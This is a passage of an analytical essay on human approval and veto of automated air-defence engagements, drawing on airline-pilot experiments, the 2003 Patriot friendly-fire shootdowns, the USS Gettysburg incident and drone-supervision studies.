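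## How approval fails

Under management by consent, a person approves every launch but may do so without checking anything. In the silence model, the chance of firing on a wrong target under consent is p(1 − d), where p is the chance that the operator decides in time and d is the chance that an operator who decides in time catches the error. If d is zero, the chance of firing is p, and the operator prevents a wrongful engagement only by being too slow to approve it. An operator who never catches errors and always decides in time fires on every wrong target, as automatic fire would.

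A careful operator can still have a d close to zero if the screen shows only the evidence the computer has already used. Suppose the computer labels 100 tracks as missiles because each one flies like a missile and doesn't answer the IFF challenge, but ten of them are friendly jets with dead transponders. An operator who rechecks the speed, course and IFF result will find that all 100 tracks meet the criteria, and will approve shots at all ten friendly jets. Calling an airbase that is expecting six of those jets would cut the number to four.

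Extra approvers help less when they all rely on the same information. If three people each have an independent, even chance of spotting an error, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same wrong label, and it fools either all of them or none, they will miss the error half the time, as one person would.

Training that rewards speed can lead crews to approve more wrong targets. Suppose a crew answers in time for 60 percent of tracks and, among those tracks, rejects half the wrong targets and 2 percent of the real threats. It fires on 59 percent of real threats and 30 percent of wrong targets. After the training, it answers in time for 95 percent of tracks but rejects only 10 percent of the wrong targets it examines. It now fires on 93 percent of real threats and about 86 percent of wrong targets. An exercise with only enemy missiles as targets would show the first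 increase but not the second, so the crew would appear to have improved greatly.

### An experiment with 30 airline pilots

Some of the most direct evidence on how well people check what they approve comes from airliner cockpits. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions on routes and altitudes. The automation proposed goals and actions, and the pilots had to decide whether to approve them. Every scenario contained a different conflict, so a pilot who missed the conflict and consented was approving a mistake.

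Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish conflicts over the goal from conflicts over how the automation carries it out. Their paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, is apparently an earlier one on the same experiment.

| Conflict | What the pilot had to notice |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The clearance clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight |
| Impossible goal | The aircraft cannot obey the clearance from where it is, as when a controller tells it to "descend" to an altitude above it |
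| Implementation | The automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or does the task in an unexpected or undesirable way |

They also varied the time pressure, whether the display showed clearances as text or graphically, and the use of "gating", in which the system loads data-link clearances directly into the flight computers.

The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and missed those most often when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

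People can overlook a machine doing more than they asked. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes an example. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete every altitude restriction on the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check particular instruments for signs that the system is doing what they expect, instead of scanning everything, so they check that the new runway appears and have no reason to look for deleted restrictions.

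A weapon operator who checks only for a missile label, a closing course and no IFF reply could find all three and still miss the fact that mattered. For example, the track might be a late flight on its way home, and the operator would not know because nobody had opened the page that showed this.

Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page they needed to catch an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In another study, pilots often accepted risky routes from a planning aid that did not account for where bad weather was heading. Olson treats this as a loss of authority because the pilots were free to refuse the advice, but the reasoning behind it was too complex for them to judge.

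In the research that Olson summarises, people under time pressure use less of the available information, give more weight to the sources they consider important, and settle on one strategy. For a weapon operator, the most prominent source is usually the computer's label, so a hurried approval will probably follow the label more closely than an unhurried one. Pilots can also be slow to notice the results of their own commands. In 1995, a Boeing 757 crew approaching Cali in Colombia, rushed by a late change of plan, entered the code for the wrong radio beacon. The crew took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft had turned the wrong way, and it later flew into a mountain.

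Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that the pilots' high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to missed conflicts. The first finding suggests that people can approve a mistake because they trust whoever sent the instruction. The second suggests that automation bias does not explain every bad approval, since pilots who distrusted the automation missed more conflicts. Perhaps these pilots also understood the automation less well.

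In weapon engagement, a misidentified jet is more like a goal conflict than an implementation conflict, because the mistake is in the choice of target, not in how the system attacks it. That is mildly encouraging, since the pilots did better on goal conflicts. But a pilot can look at the altimeter to see that a clearance is impossible, while a weapon operator has no instrument that shows a "missile" to be a jet. Every scenario in the experiment also contained a conflict, whereas an operator on a real watch might approve hundreds of correct proposals before a wrong one came up, and would probably look less closely by then. Olson and Sarter tested only consent, so their results can't show whether the same pilots would have caught more errors with a veto.

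Olson and Sarter also surveyed 206 airline pilots about consent, exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because they wanted to stay in control, but they moved towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task mattered little. In the same survey, 78 percent said automation had surprised them.

The pilots were more willing to give up approval when time was short, which is also when approval caught fewer errors in the experiment. That preference is reasonable if approving takes attention the pilot needs elsewhere. For air defence, the survey results support both giving up approval and keeping it, because a raid brings time pressure and a heavy workload, but deciding to shoot at an aircraft is about as critical as a task can be.

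### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The best public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry's findings.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It had followed the published speeds and heights and was beginning its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base, at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The system sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The track met all the classification criteria, and the crew fired in self-defence.

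The Tornado was wrongly labelled an anti-radiation missile because the criteria for that label were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, instead of those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado starting its descent met the criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter.

Patriot's computer used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a hostile missile, so the missing reply added little evidence beyond the missile symbol. A crew that saw the symbol and then saw that the track had not replied could still easily have felt that one confirmed the other.

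The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the crew didn't know because no warning appeared in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF successfully before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The battery should also have been able to use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all Coalition aircraft in the war used, but it did not have the codes loaded, which the board counted as a contributory factor. The codes would have made no difference, though, if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's entire IFF set.

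Another factor on the board's list is "autonomous Patriot battery operation", which means that the battery was separated from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew could withhold its approval, but it had little information that might have given it a reason to.

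The crew had about a minute to decide, which is long compared with the time a ship has against a supersonic missile. The board thought the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the crew would probably have avoided the error by waiting. But the board found that Patriot crews learned the same habits of speed and trust that Hawley describes, and that this crew had trained mainly on generic threats instead of specific Iraqi ones or false alarms. The screen also showed what appeared to be a missile homing in on the crew's own radar, so waiting would not have seemed safe.

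American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports on a separate investigation by US Central Command. The investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules as a cause because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had mislabelled.

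The rules let the crew fire at a track that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and this one did. A more diligent crew following the same procedure could have approved the same shot, which makes these findings more worrying than negligence would have been. Several of the board's and its reviewer's recommendations would take effect before anyone has to approve a shot, such as an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

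This may not have been management by consent. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew "launched the missile" and had to decide "whether to engage", which suggests that they approved the shot, as does the usual story of a young lieutenant making the decision. But the Ministry never names the engagement mode, and Hawley says some batteries in that war were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Both accounts could be true of one battery if it fired automatically on ballistic missiles but needed approval to engage an anti-radiation missile. The crew may also have let an automatic shot go ahead.

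The engagement probably required the crew's consent. Even if the crew had only a veto, the lesson about their information would be much the same, because they would have relied on the same screen and training to decide whether to use it.

### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser that fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea in December 2024 had a much larger crew than a Patriot battery and many more sources of information. The Navy's investigators attributed the decision to fire to its captain. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they called it "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said people at several levels could have prevented it.

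Air Force Times reports that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" when they should have appeared as friendly. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the computer had labelled the jet a missile. Public accounts don't explain exactly how the unknown tracks became cruise missiles in the crew's minds, but the crew had reason to expect missiles. The Houthis had answered that night's American strikes with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, and the crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed.

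According to The War Zone, the crew also had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagements because the ship's helicopter was landing, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the watch in the combat information centre had changed over while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault.

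Ignorance of the fault matters because it changes how much a missing reply is worth. Suppose one in five unidentified tracks approaching the ship is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. No missile sends a valid reply. If IFF is working, perhaps one friendly jet in 50 fails to show one, and the chance that a track with no reply is a missile is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 93%

If a fault loses four out of five friendly replies, the chance is

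0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 24%

With these invented numbers, two operators could look at the same screen and reasonably reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether the previous watch had mentioned the fault. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and the main data link were working.

Unlike the Patriot crew, the people around Gettysburg's captain had better evidence. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators as finding that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names as causes too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior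 is about to make a mistake.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in February 2025, months before the Navy released its findings, and relied on unnamed sources, so the details are closer to informed opinion than to established fact. According to Eyer, one operator had received a valid encrypted IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Someone aboard the carrier said over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully or persistently enough for anyone to act on it.

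If Eyer is right, the captain's approval was uninformed even though the information was available a few metres away. The official finding that people had enough information fits this account, as does the investigators' remark that the captain had low situational awareness and that the team "was unable to help him regain it".

Eyer also writes that ships under attack that night had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Such a rule weakens consent considerably. A person still approves each shot, but anything unidentified is presumed hostile, so failing to recognise a friend becomes a reason to fire. Broken IFF equipment then removes a safeguard and also makes friendly aircraft permitted targets.

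The public record doesn't settle which mode the ship was using. News accounts of the investigation do not give its Aegis setting, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* describes the report as the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released on the deployment. The evidence points towards management by consent, because investigators repeatedly refer to the captain's decision to shoot, although a captain who ordered the launch key to green with Auto-Special active would also have made such a decision. The ship also targeted a third friendly jet without firing on it, which would be a little surprising if a doctrine statement had been launching missiles by itself.

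The cruiser, as air-defence commander, could act without asking, but the admiral commanding the strike group, or the officer on watch for the admiral, could overrule it. Eyer calls this arrangement "command by negation". Task & Purpose reports the investigators' view that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The engagement therefore seems to have been subject to approval on one ship and a veto on another, and neither prevented the error.

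The Navy's remedies dealt with information and training. Officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem also affected other ships, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. They also described 15 training initiatives. Working IFF would give a captain a better basis for approving or refusing a shot, and would also help an operator who could only veto one.

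The friendly-fire losses over Kuwait in early March 2026 are weak evidence about either engagement mode. Three US Air Force F-15Es went down while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, and a ground-based air-defence system was at first rumoured to have shot them down. According to TWZ (2026), the Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles and hit all three jets, whose crews survived. TWZ could not confirm this independently, though it thought the damage to one of the jets fitted an air-to-air missile. If the report is right, a pilot chose the targets and fired on them, and no air-defence battery's mode switch was involved.

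### Whether consent keeps operators engaged

The JAPCC essay argues for management by consent on the grounds that it requires the operator to stay actively engaged, which should reduce automation bias. The essay does not test this claim, and the evidence supports only part of it.

Operators can approve mistakes even when they must act to give consent, as Olson and Sarter's pilots often did. The Patriot crew apparently acted within the minute it had, and Gettysburg's captain approved two shots. In all of these cases, someone was attending to the problem and made a decision, but lacked a reason to doubt the proposal, or the time and habit to look for one.

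Automation bias is also only part of the problem. It means accepting a machine's output without checking it sufficiently, which implies that a sufficient check was possible, and for the Tornado it may not have been. An unbiased operator who saw a missile symbol, a matching flight path and no IFF reply, and who had only a radio relay to headquarters, might well have fired. Breaking Defense reports that Gettysburg's investigators criticised the crew's over-reliance on information from the ship's technology, which is closer to automation bias. But part of the crew's mistake was trusting that broken equipment was working, and requiring someone to press a button does not correct that.

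The case for consent is stronger when it is compared with management by exception. Saad and Meyer's results suggest that vetoing may engage operators even less than approving does. Consent can also give operators more time, as it does with Patriot, and the weapon does not fire if a distracted operator fails to respond. This argument holds even if operators are poor at approving, as long as they would be no better at vetoing.

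Shootdown inquiries are a poor way to measure that difference because they start from the shots that went wrong. When an operator correctly refuses to fire on a proposed target, the aircraft lands and there is usually no investigation. Press accounts of the destroyer Carney's deployment, for example, count its engagements but not the proposed shots that its crew turned down. Outsiders may therefore know about a navy or army's few terrible approvals but not its long record of good refusals.

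The JAPCC essay's other suggestion, which is more promising than consent itself, is to display the elements of a decision explicitly and make the operator critique them and consider alternatives. A Patriot crew with a minute to spare could have used a display that separated the flight path from the missing IFF reply and warned that the battery had no Mode 1 codes. A crew with nine seconds could not have critiqued much, and a better display could not have supplied the flight information that the battery was unable to receive.

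Units could measure how well crews catch wrong proposals by planting some in exercises, such as proposals to engage friendly jets with dead transponders. The share rejected would estimate d directly. If a crew approved all 20 planted proposals, one could say with 95 percent confidence that it catches fewer than about 14 percent of such errors.

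## How a veto fails

Under management by exception, an operator must do four things to save a friendly aircraft that the system has mislabelled: notice that the system is about to fire, know that it needs no approval, find a reason to doubt the target, and stop the shot before the interceptor arrives. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. The shot goes ahead against the other 34 percent of mislabelled aircraft. At 80 percent per step, it goes ahead against 59 percent.

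Under management by consent, failing at the first or last step does not harm a friendly aircraft, but failing to doubt the target is as dangerous as it is under management by exception.

A veto can also fail because the operator is wrong about the mode. An operator who thinks the weapon needs approval can refuse a shot by doing nothing, but if the weapon is actually in automatic mode, it will fire. In the silence model, an operator who doesn't respond has not decided, whereas this operator has correctly decided not to fire. In the opposite case, the operator thinks the weapon will fire automatically when it actually needs approval, so it doesn't fire and a missile gets through.

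### How long an operator has to object

As the Patriot example showed, a crew can have less time to veto a launch than to approve one when the computer fires at the first good opportunity. Without a built-in delay such as Patriot's operator override time, the crew has no time to veto the launch if the target is already within range when the computer finishes processing it. The crew can then stop the engagement only by destroying the interceptor in flight.

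The earlier ship example, with an interceptor that averages about 830 metres per second, shows how much time the crew can lose this way. The table shows how much time the crew has to stop a shot in each mode, if the crew can abort until impact.

| Target's speed | Consent | Exception with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| 290 m/s | 68 s (62 before launch, 6 in flight) | 22 s (all in flight) |
| 900 m/s | 15 s (9 before launch, 6 in flight) | 11 s (all in flight) |

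Management by exception gives the crew 46 seconds less to check the slow target, but only about 4 seconds less to check the fast one. Friendly aircraft are mostly slow, so automatic fire removes the most checking time from the tracks that most need it.

A built-in delay adds less time than its full length, because the target is closer at launch and the interceptor's flight is shorter. Ten seconds of delay would raise the 22 seconds to about 29. Against the fast target, ten seconds would be slightly too long, because the last useful launch comes after nine.

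An abort is also a worse veto than a hold. A crew that holds fire before launch can change its mind a few seconds later and still shoot, while an abort may give up the only shot. To abort, the operator has to notice the launch and then act against a decision the system has already carried out.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, describes the Patriot operator's role in automatic mode as little more than a veto, with only a few seconds to use it. That figure comes from a television news report. It is plausible for a ballistic missile, but a unit that set the override time to its maximum of 30 seconds would have longer. A longer delay would do less to address the study's second objection, that an operator who lacks a workable idea of how the computer reaches its decisions is poorly placed to second-guess them.

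### Keeping watch when little happens

In early 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory about the previous year's Patriot shootdowns. Hawley quotes him as asking, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Vane described the crew's day as boredom followed by a final minute of panic.

People are bad at vigilance, which is sustained attention to rare events. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research from 1982 which found that when little is happening on a display, even highly motivated operators find it hard to maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour.

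Patriot crews in 2003 had to watch for far longer than that. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot batteries, and the war's main phase lasted about 30 days. If all 40 were present throughout, the 11 US engagements average one per battery every 109 days. At least 29 of the 40 batteries never fired. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so almost nothing a crew saw on its screen required action.

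Designers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them fill in a log. Hawley and colleagues point out that people can make entries without thinking about what the entries mean.

Besides attention, an operator needs what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what it will do next. A Patriot operator could be looking at the right symbol without understanding what it means or anticipating what it will do. Hawley and colleagues cite evidence that people are slower to detect an abnormal situation when automation has taken over direct control, and then take longer to intervene correctly. Hawley reads Vane's minute of panic as an example of this, with the crew scrambling to work out what was happening before it could decide anything.

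In experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, failures did more damage the more reliable the automation was. This weakens the usual argument for management by exception, which is that people need only a veto because the machine is nearly always right. Operators get less practice at spotting errors when the machine makes fewer of them. Saad and Meyer's 2025 finding that people contribute less when they supervise a decision than when a machine advises them also weakens the case for giving people only a veto.

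Hawley and colleagues drew these findings from research in other fields, not from measurements of Patriot crews, and the half-hour figure is decades old. The findings give reason to expect a vetoing operator's attention to lapse, but they do not provide a number for the silence model.

Skills also fade over years. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a 2003 Army briefing that said tactical control officers had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air other than ballistic missiles, because training had focused on those missiles for 12 years. Hawley and colleagues add that automation makes crew members talk to each other less, so they may coordinate badly when they suddenly have to. Simulator practice is the standard remedy, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and even a known one can be hard to reproduce.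 In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes how the manufacturer's trainer in Kuwait could not get a Patriot system to reproduce, for practice, the false missile tracks that crews were seeing on their screens.

Vane's question led to what the laboratory called the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley writes that Vane wanted to know how air defence had got into a position where such incidents were almost inevitable. Vane did not want another account of what individual operators had done. The project's staff spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

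The project's answer concerned design, staffing and training much more than the alertness of individual operators. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to deal with the rest, without checking whether people could do that job. Hawley calls this undisciplined automation. The Army then put inexperienced soldiers in key positions and trained them in what its own board of inquiry called "rote drills". The team recommended rethinking what operators were supposed to do and developing more expert crews, rather than telling operators to pay closer attention.

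Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, also describes a problem other than boredom. The crews had plenty to look at but had difficulty telling which alarms to believe, because their screens repeatedly showed missiles that did not exist. On one occasion in Kuwait, a contractor burst into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot, and they told Riggs's team they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

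### Stepping in too early or too late

An alert operator who suspects a mistake still has to decide when to act. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in 1999, using a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases.

The participants were four working controllers with nearly 14 years' experience on average, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher. They studied mock pages from a future controllers' handbook, then gathered around a picture of a radar display showing two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft's transponder signalled that its radio had failed. The aircraft had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting had also failed, so nobody knew how high it was. The participants also disagreed about whether it would continue to its home airport or land somewhere nearer.

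One controller proposed taking control of every incoming aircraft at once and spacing them five miles apart. The others objected that this would be a "mad scramble" and might leave the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. They then considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre, which would have flooded a busy controller with messages. Taking control of only the aircraft at the front seemed risky because nobody could predict what those behind would do. A general warning would have been of little use because they didn't know where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

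Dekker and Woods conclude that management by exception puts the controller in a double bind. Early on, the controller has too little evidence to justify taking control away from pilots, and would have to take it from many of them. By the time the evidence is good, the situation may have deteriorated too far for the controller to contribute much. They argue that training and experience cannot remove this dilemma. An alarm doesn't remove it either, because somebody has to choose its threshold, and it will typically sound too early or too late.

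In this small exercise, six people discussed one radio failure over still pictures with no time limit, although Dekker and Woods report similar results from other incidents in the same series. The researchers did not run the incident under ordinary air traffic control, so the study can't show that the participants would have done better with more direct control. The participants failed to agree even with time to talk, so the lack of time pressure matters less than it might seem.

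The dilemma carries over only partly to weapons. A controller who steps in late has to direct several aircraft through a developing emergency, while a weapon operator only has to press a switch before time runs out. Early intervention can also leave time to fire. In the ship example, a crew could hold fire on the slow target for 30 seconds and still have half a minute in which to launch. A crew that routinely did this would be practising management by consent with an extra button press. Against the fast target, a 30-second hold would forfeit the shot, so the operator would have to choose between intervening on thin evidence and waiting until it was too late to intervene.

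Dekker and Woods also worry that controllers will not learn from experience, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary. In air defence, failing to intervene often hides the evidence. A crew that vetoes a shot at a friendly jet can find out what it was after it lands. If the shot goes ahead, the track disappears from the screen, as it would if the target had been a real missile.

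### The F/A-18 near Karbala

Shortly after midnight on 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile hit one of two US Navy F/A-18s near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Since the Tornado shootdown ten days earlier, some units had kept their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. This amounted to management by consent, improvised with a switch meant for another purpose.

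That night the system reported a ballistic missile, which in Hawley's account was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which summarises US Central Command's findings, one battery reported the missile to its command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected it and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the operators more confident, probably more than was justified, since whatever caused a false track on one radar may well have caused one on the other.

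Riggs, citing unnamed sources, adds that the track did not look like the false tracks the soldiers had seen. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point at the position of Echo Battery, the unit that fired.

The tactical director at the battalion's command centre then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Once a launcher was ready, the computer needed no further order to fire, and the first available launcher fired.

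| Stage | Mode for ballistic missiles | Launchers | If nobody does anything more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the precaution | Automatic | Ready | The system fires |
| After the Tornado shootdown | Automatic | Standby | It does not fire |
| After the director's order | Automatic | Ready | It fires |

The mode switch stayed in the same position throughout, but the default changed twice, the second time unintentionally. In a battery set to semi-automatic, the same order would have had the effect the director intended, because an operator would still have had to authorise the shot.

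This confusion is easy to understand. A Patriot battery of that period apparently had two engagement modes for aircraft and two for ballistic missiles, two identification modes, three weapons control statuses, and launchers that could be ready or on standby. That makes 48 combinations, and a tactical director could be overseeing six batteries. For a ballistic missile track, only the missile engagement mode and the launchers' status mattered here, which leaves four combinations. The order produced the only one that led to an automatic launch.

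Riggs writes that two missiles had launched before anyone could open the data page showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Hawley explains that Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. This one probably searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. According to Riggs, the screens in the shelter showed a destroyed missile, and the crew was euphoric.

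The accounts conflict over what the command centre ordered. In the Post's version of Central Command's summary, it ordered the launch of two missiles. If so, this was a deliberate engagement and belongs with the failures of approval. Hawley's version is more convincing because it gives the wording of the order, Hawley had studied the inquiry documents, and Riggs's sources had already described an order to bring up the launchers. Hawley also calls the order "tantamount" to an order to engage, which may explain Central Command's summary. But Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so an exact reconstruction may be impossible.

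A second battery nearly shot down the other F/A-18. Riggs's sources say that Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw that jet's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile and received orders to launch. Its officers waited, examined the flight data and held fire. They had more time than Echo because they were further from the front. Waiting must also have been enough to prevent the shot, however their switches were set. The comparison comes from anonymous sources and involves only two batteries, but it is a rare report of operators refusing a wrong target.

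### Whether the director should have aborted

An Army board of inquiry later recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand for not terminating the engagement. The board thought enough evidence had emerged after the launch to justify destroying the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning of it.

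The case for the board's view is that an in-flight abort was the last veto available and that Alpha's officers recognized the same kind of label as false. According to Riggs, radars were also showing friendly aircraft in the area.

How good the evidence was depends on what the radar was tracking. If the computer had mislabelled the jet itself, as Central Command and Riggs's sources suggest, anyone who checked the target's speed would have seen that it was not a missile. If the track was a phantom and the interceptor came across the jet by chance, as in Hawley's later account, the speed on the screen was the phantom's and may have looked entirely like a missile's. In that case, asking whether the target was a friendly aircraft would not have revealed the danger to the jet, because the jet was not the target.

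The director would also have had to weigh the risks as they appeared at the time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the director gave the track a one in ten chance of being false and thought an interceptor fired at a false track would hit a friendly aircraft one time in a hundred. Letting the interceptor fly would then carry a one in 1,000 chance of killing a pilot. Aborting it would carry a nine in ten chance of giving up a shot at a real missile that seemed to be heading for American soldiers. Letting it fly could therefore have been reasonable at the time, even if it looks negligent once one knows, as the board did, that there was a jet and no missile.

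An unintended launch is even harder to abort. The director first had to realise that the order had started an engagement, and the time left to abort it was already running out as the interceptor flew.

Hawley's argument seems stronger, though Hawley does not describe the evidence that persuaded the board, and the full inquiry reports are classified. A stronger criticism would be that the director gave the order without checking the batteries' mode. But whoever adopted the precaution shares the blame, because it made getting ready to fire and approving the shot the same action. It is unclear whether the Army ever issued the reprimand. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

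The Army eventually replaced this improvised precaution with a Patriot feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley describes the change in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), writing that standby launchers were a poor way to prevent automatic engagements. When Weapon Safe is on, an operator must explicitly consent to engaging a track. A tactical director could then presumably order the launchers to ready and still decide afterward whether to fire.

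## Experiments comparing the two modes, and designs that switch between them

The silence model is based on the assumption that an operator with a veto catches as many of the computer's mistakes as an operator who approves each shot. Few experiments are relevant to this assumption. Those that had people work in both modes mostly come from drone research, because the US military wanted fewer people to supervise more drones.

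### Up to four drones per operator

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had operators search for targets with up to four simulated drones under manual control, management by consent and management by exception. They also varied the accuracy of the computer's advice. A review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reports that management by consent produced the best performance, the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. When the system became less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones rose, but it fell less when the operator took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

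This is the clearest experimental result in favour of consent, but it may not be robust. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2004, and the two published summaries of it conflict. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that both experiments showed consent was better. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report an advantage in the first experiment but no difference in the second. Their account is more specific, so it is safer to assume that the follow-up did not reproduce the result.

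### Strikes on cancelled targets

Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment comes closer to a weapon engagement because its drones fired. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, with a scheduled time for each strike. The 12 participants were students, officer trainees and serving military personnel, aged 20 to 42. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events (such as a new threat or a changed order) and one with 13.

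The researchers gave each participant one of four displays, so only three people used each:

| Display | What it added | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times and targets | The operator |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and advice on rescheduling | The operator |
| Super-active | The timeline, with a box for vetoing each action | The computer, unless the operator objected |

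The super-active display is management by exception, giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing. Cummings and Mitchell treat the active display as the nearest equivalent of management by consent, but it advised on the schedule, not on whether to fire. The passive display is a better comparison because it had the same timeline as the super-active one and, as under consent, nothing fired unless the operator acted.

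During the sessions, headquarters announced in a chat window that some targets were cancelled. The computer in the super-active condition kept preparing to strike them, so the operator had to connect a message in one window with a box in another. A weapon operator who hears by radio that a friendly jet is coming home has a similar task.

Each participant nominally received five such cancellations, or 60 in all, and participants struck eight of the cancelled targets. Seven of those strikes came in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones, a statistically significant difference. Participants using the manual and super-active displays struck more cancelled targets than those using the other two, but the differences between displays were not significant.

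Cummings and Mitchell read the super-active result as evidence of automation bias. That is possible, but the manual group also made more of these errors, and it had no automation firing for it. The counts are also too small to show a difference between the displays. If four of the eight errors had come from the super-active group and one from the passive group, with 15 opportunities for error in each, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

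People with the veto also scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They had fewer buttons to press and more time to look around. If the result is real, it complicates the argument that consent keeps operators better informed. Even so, knowing more about the battle evidently did not ensure that they stopped the wrong strikes.

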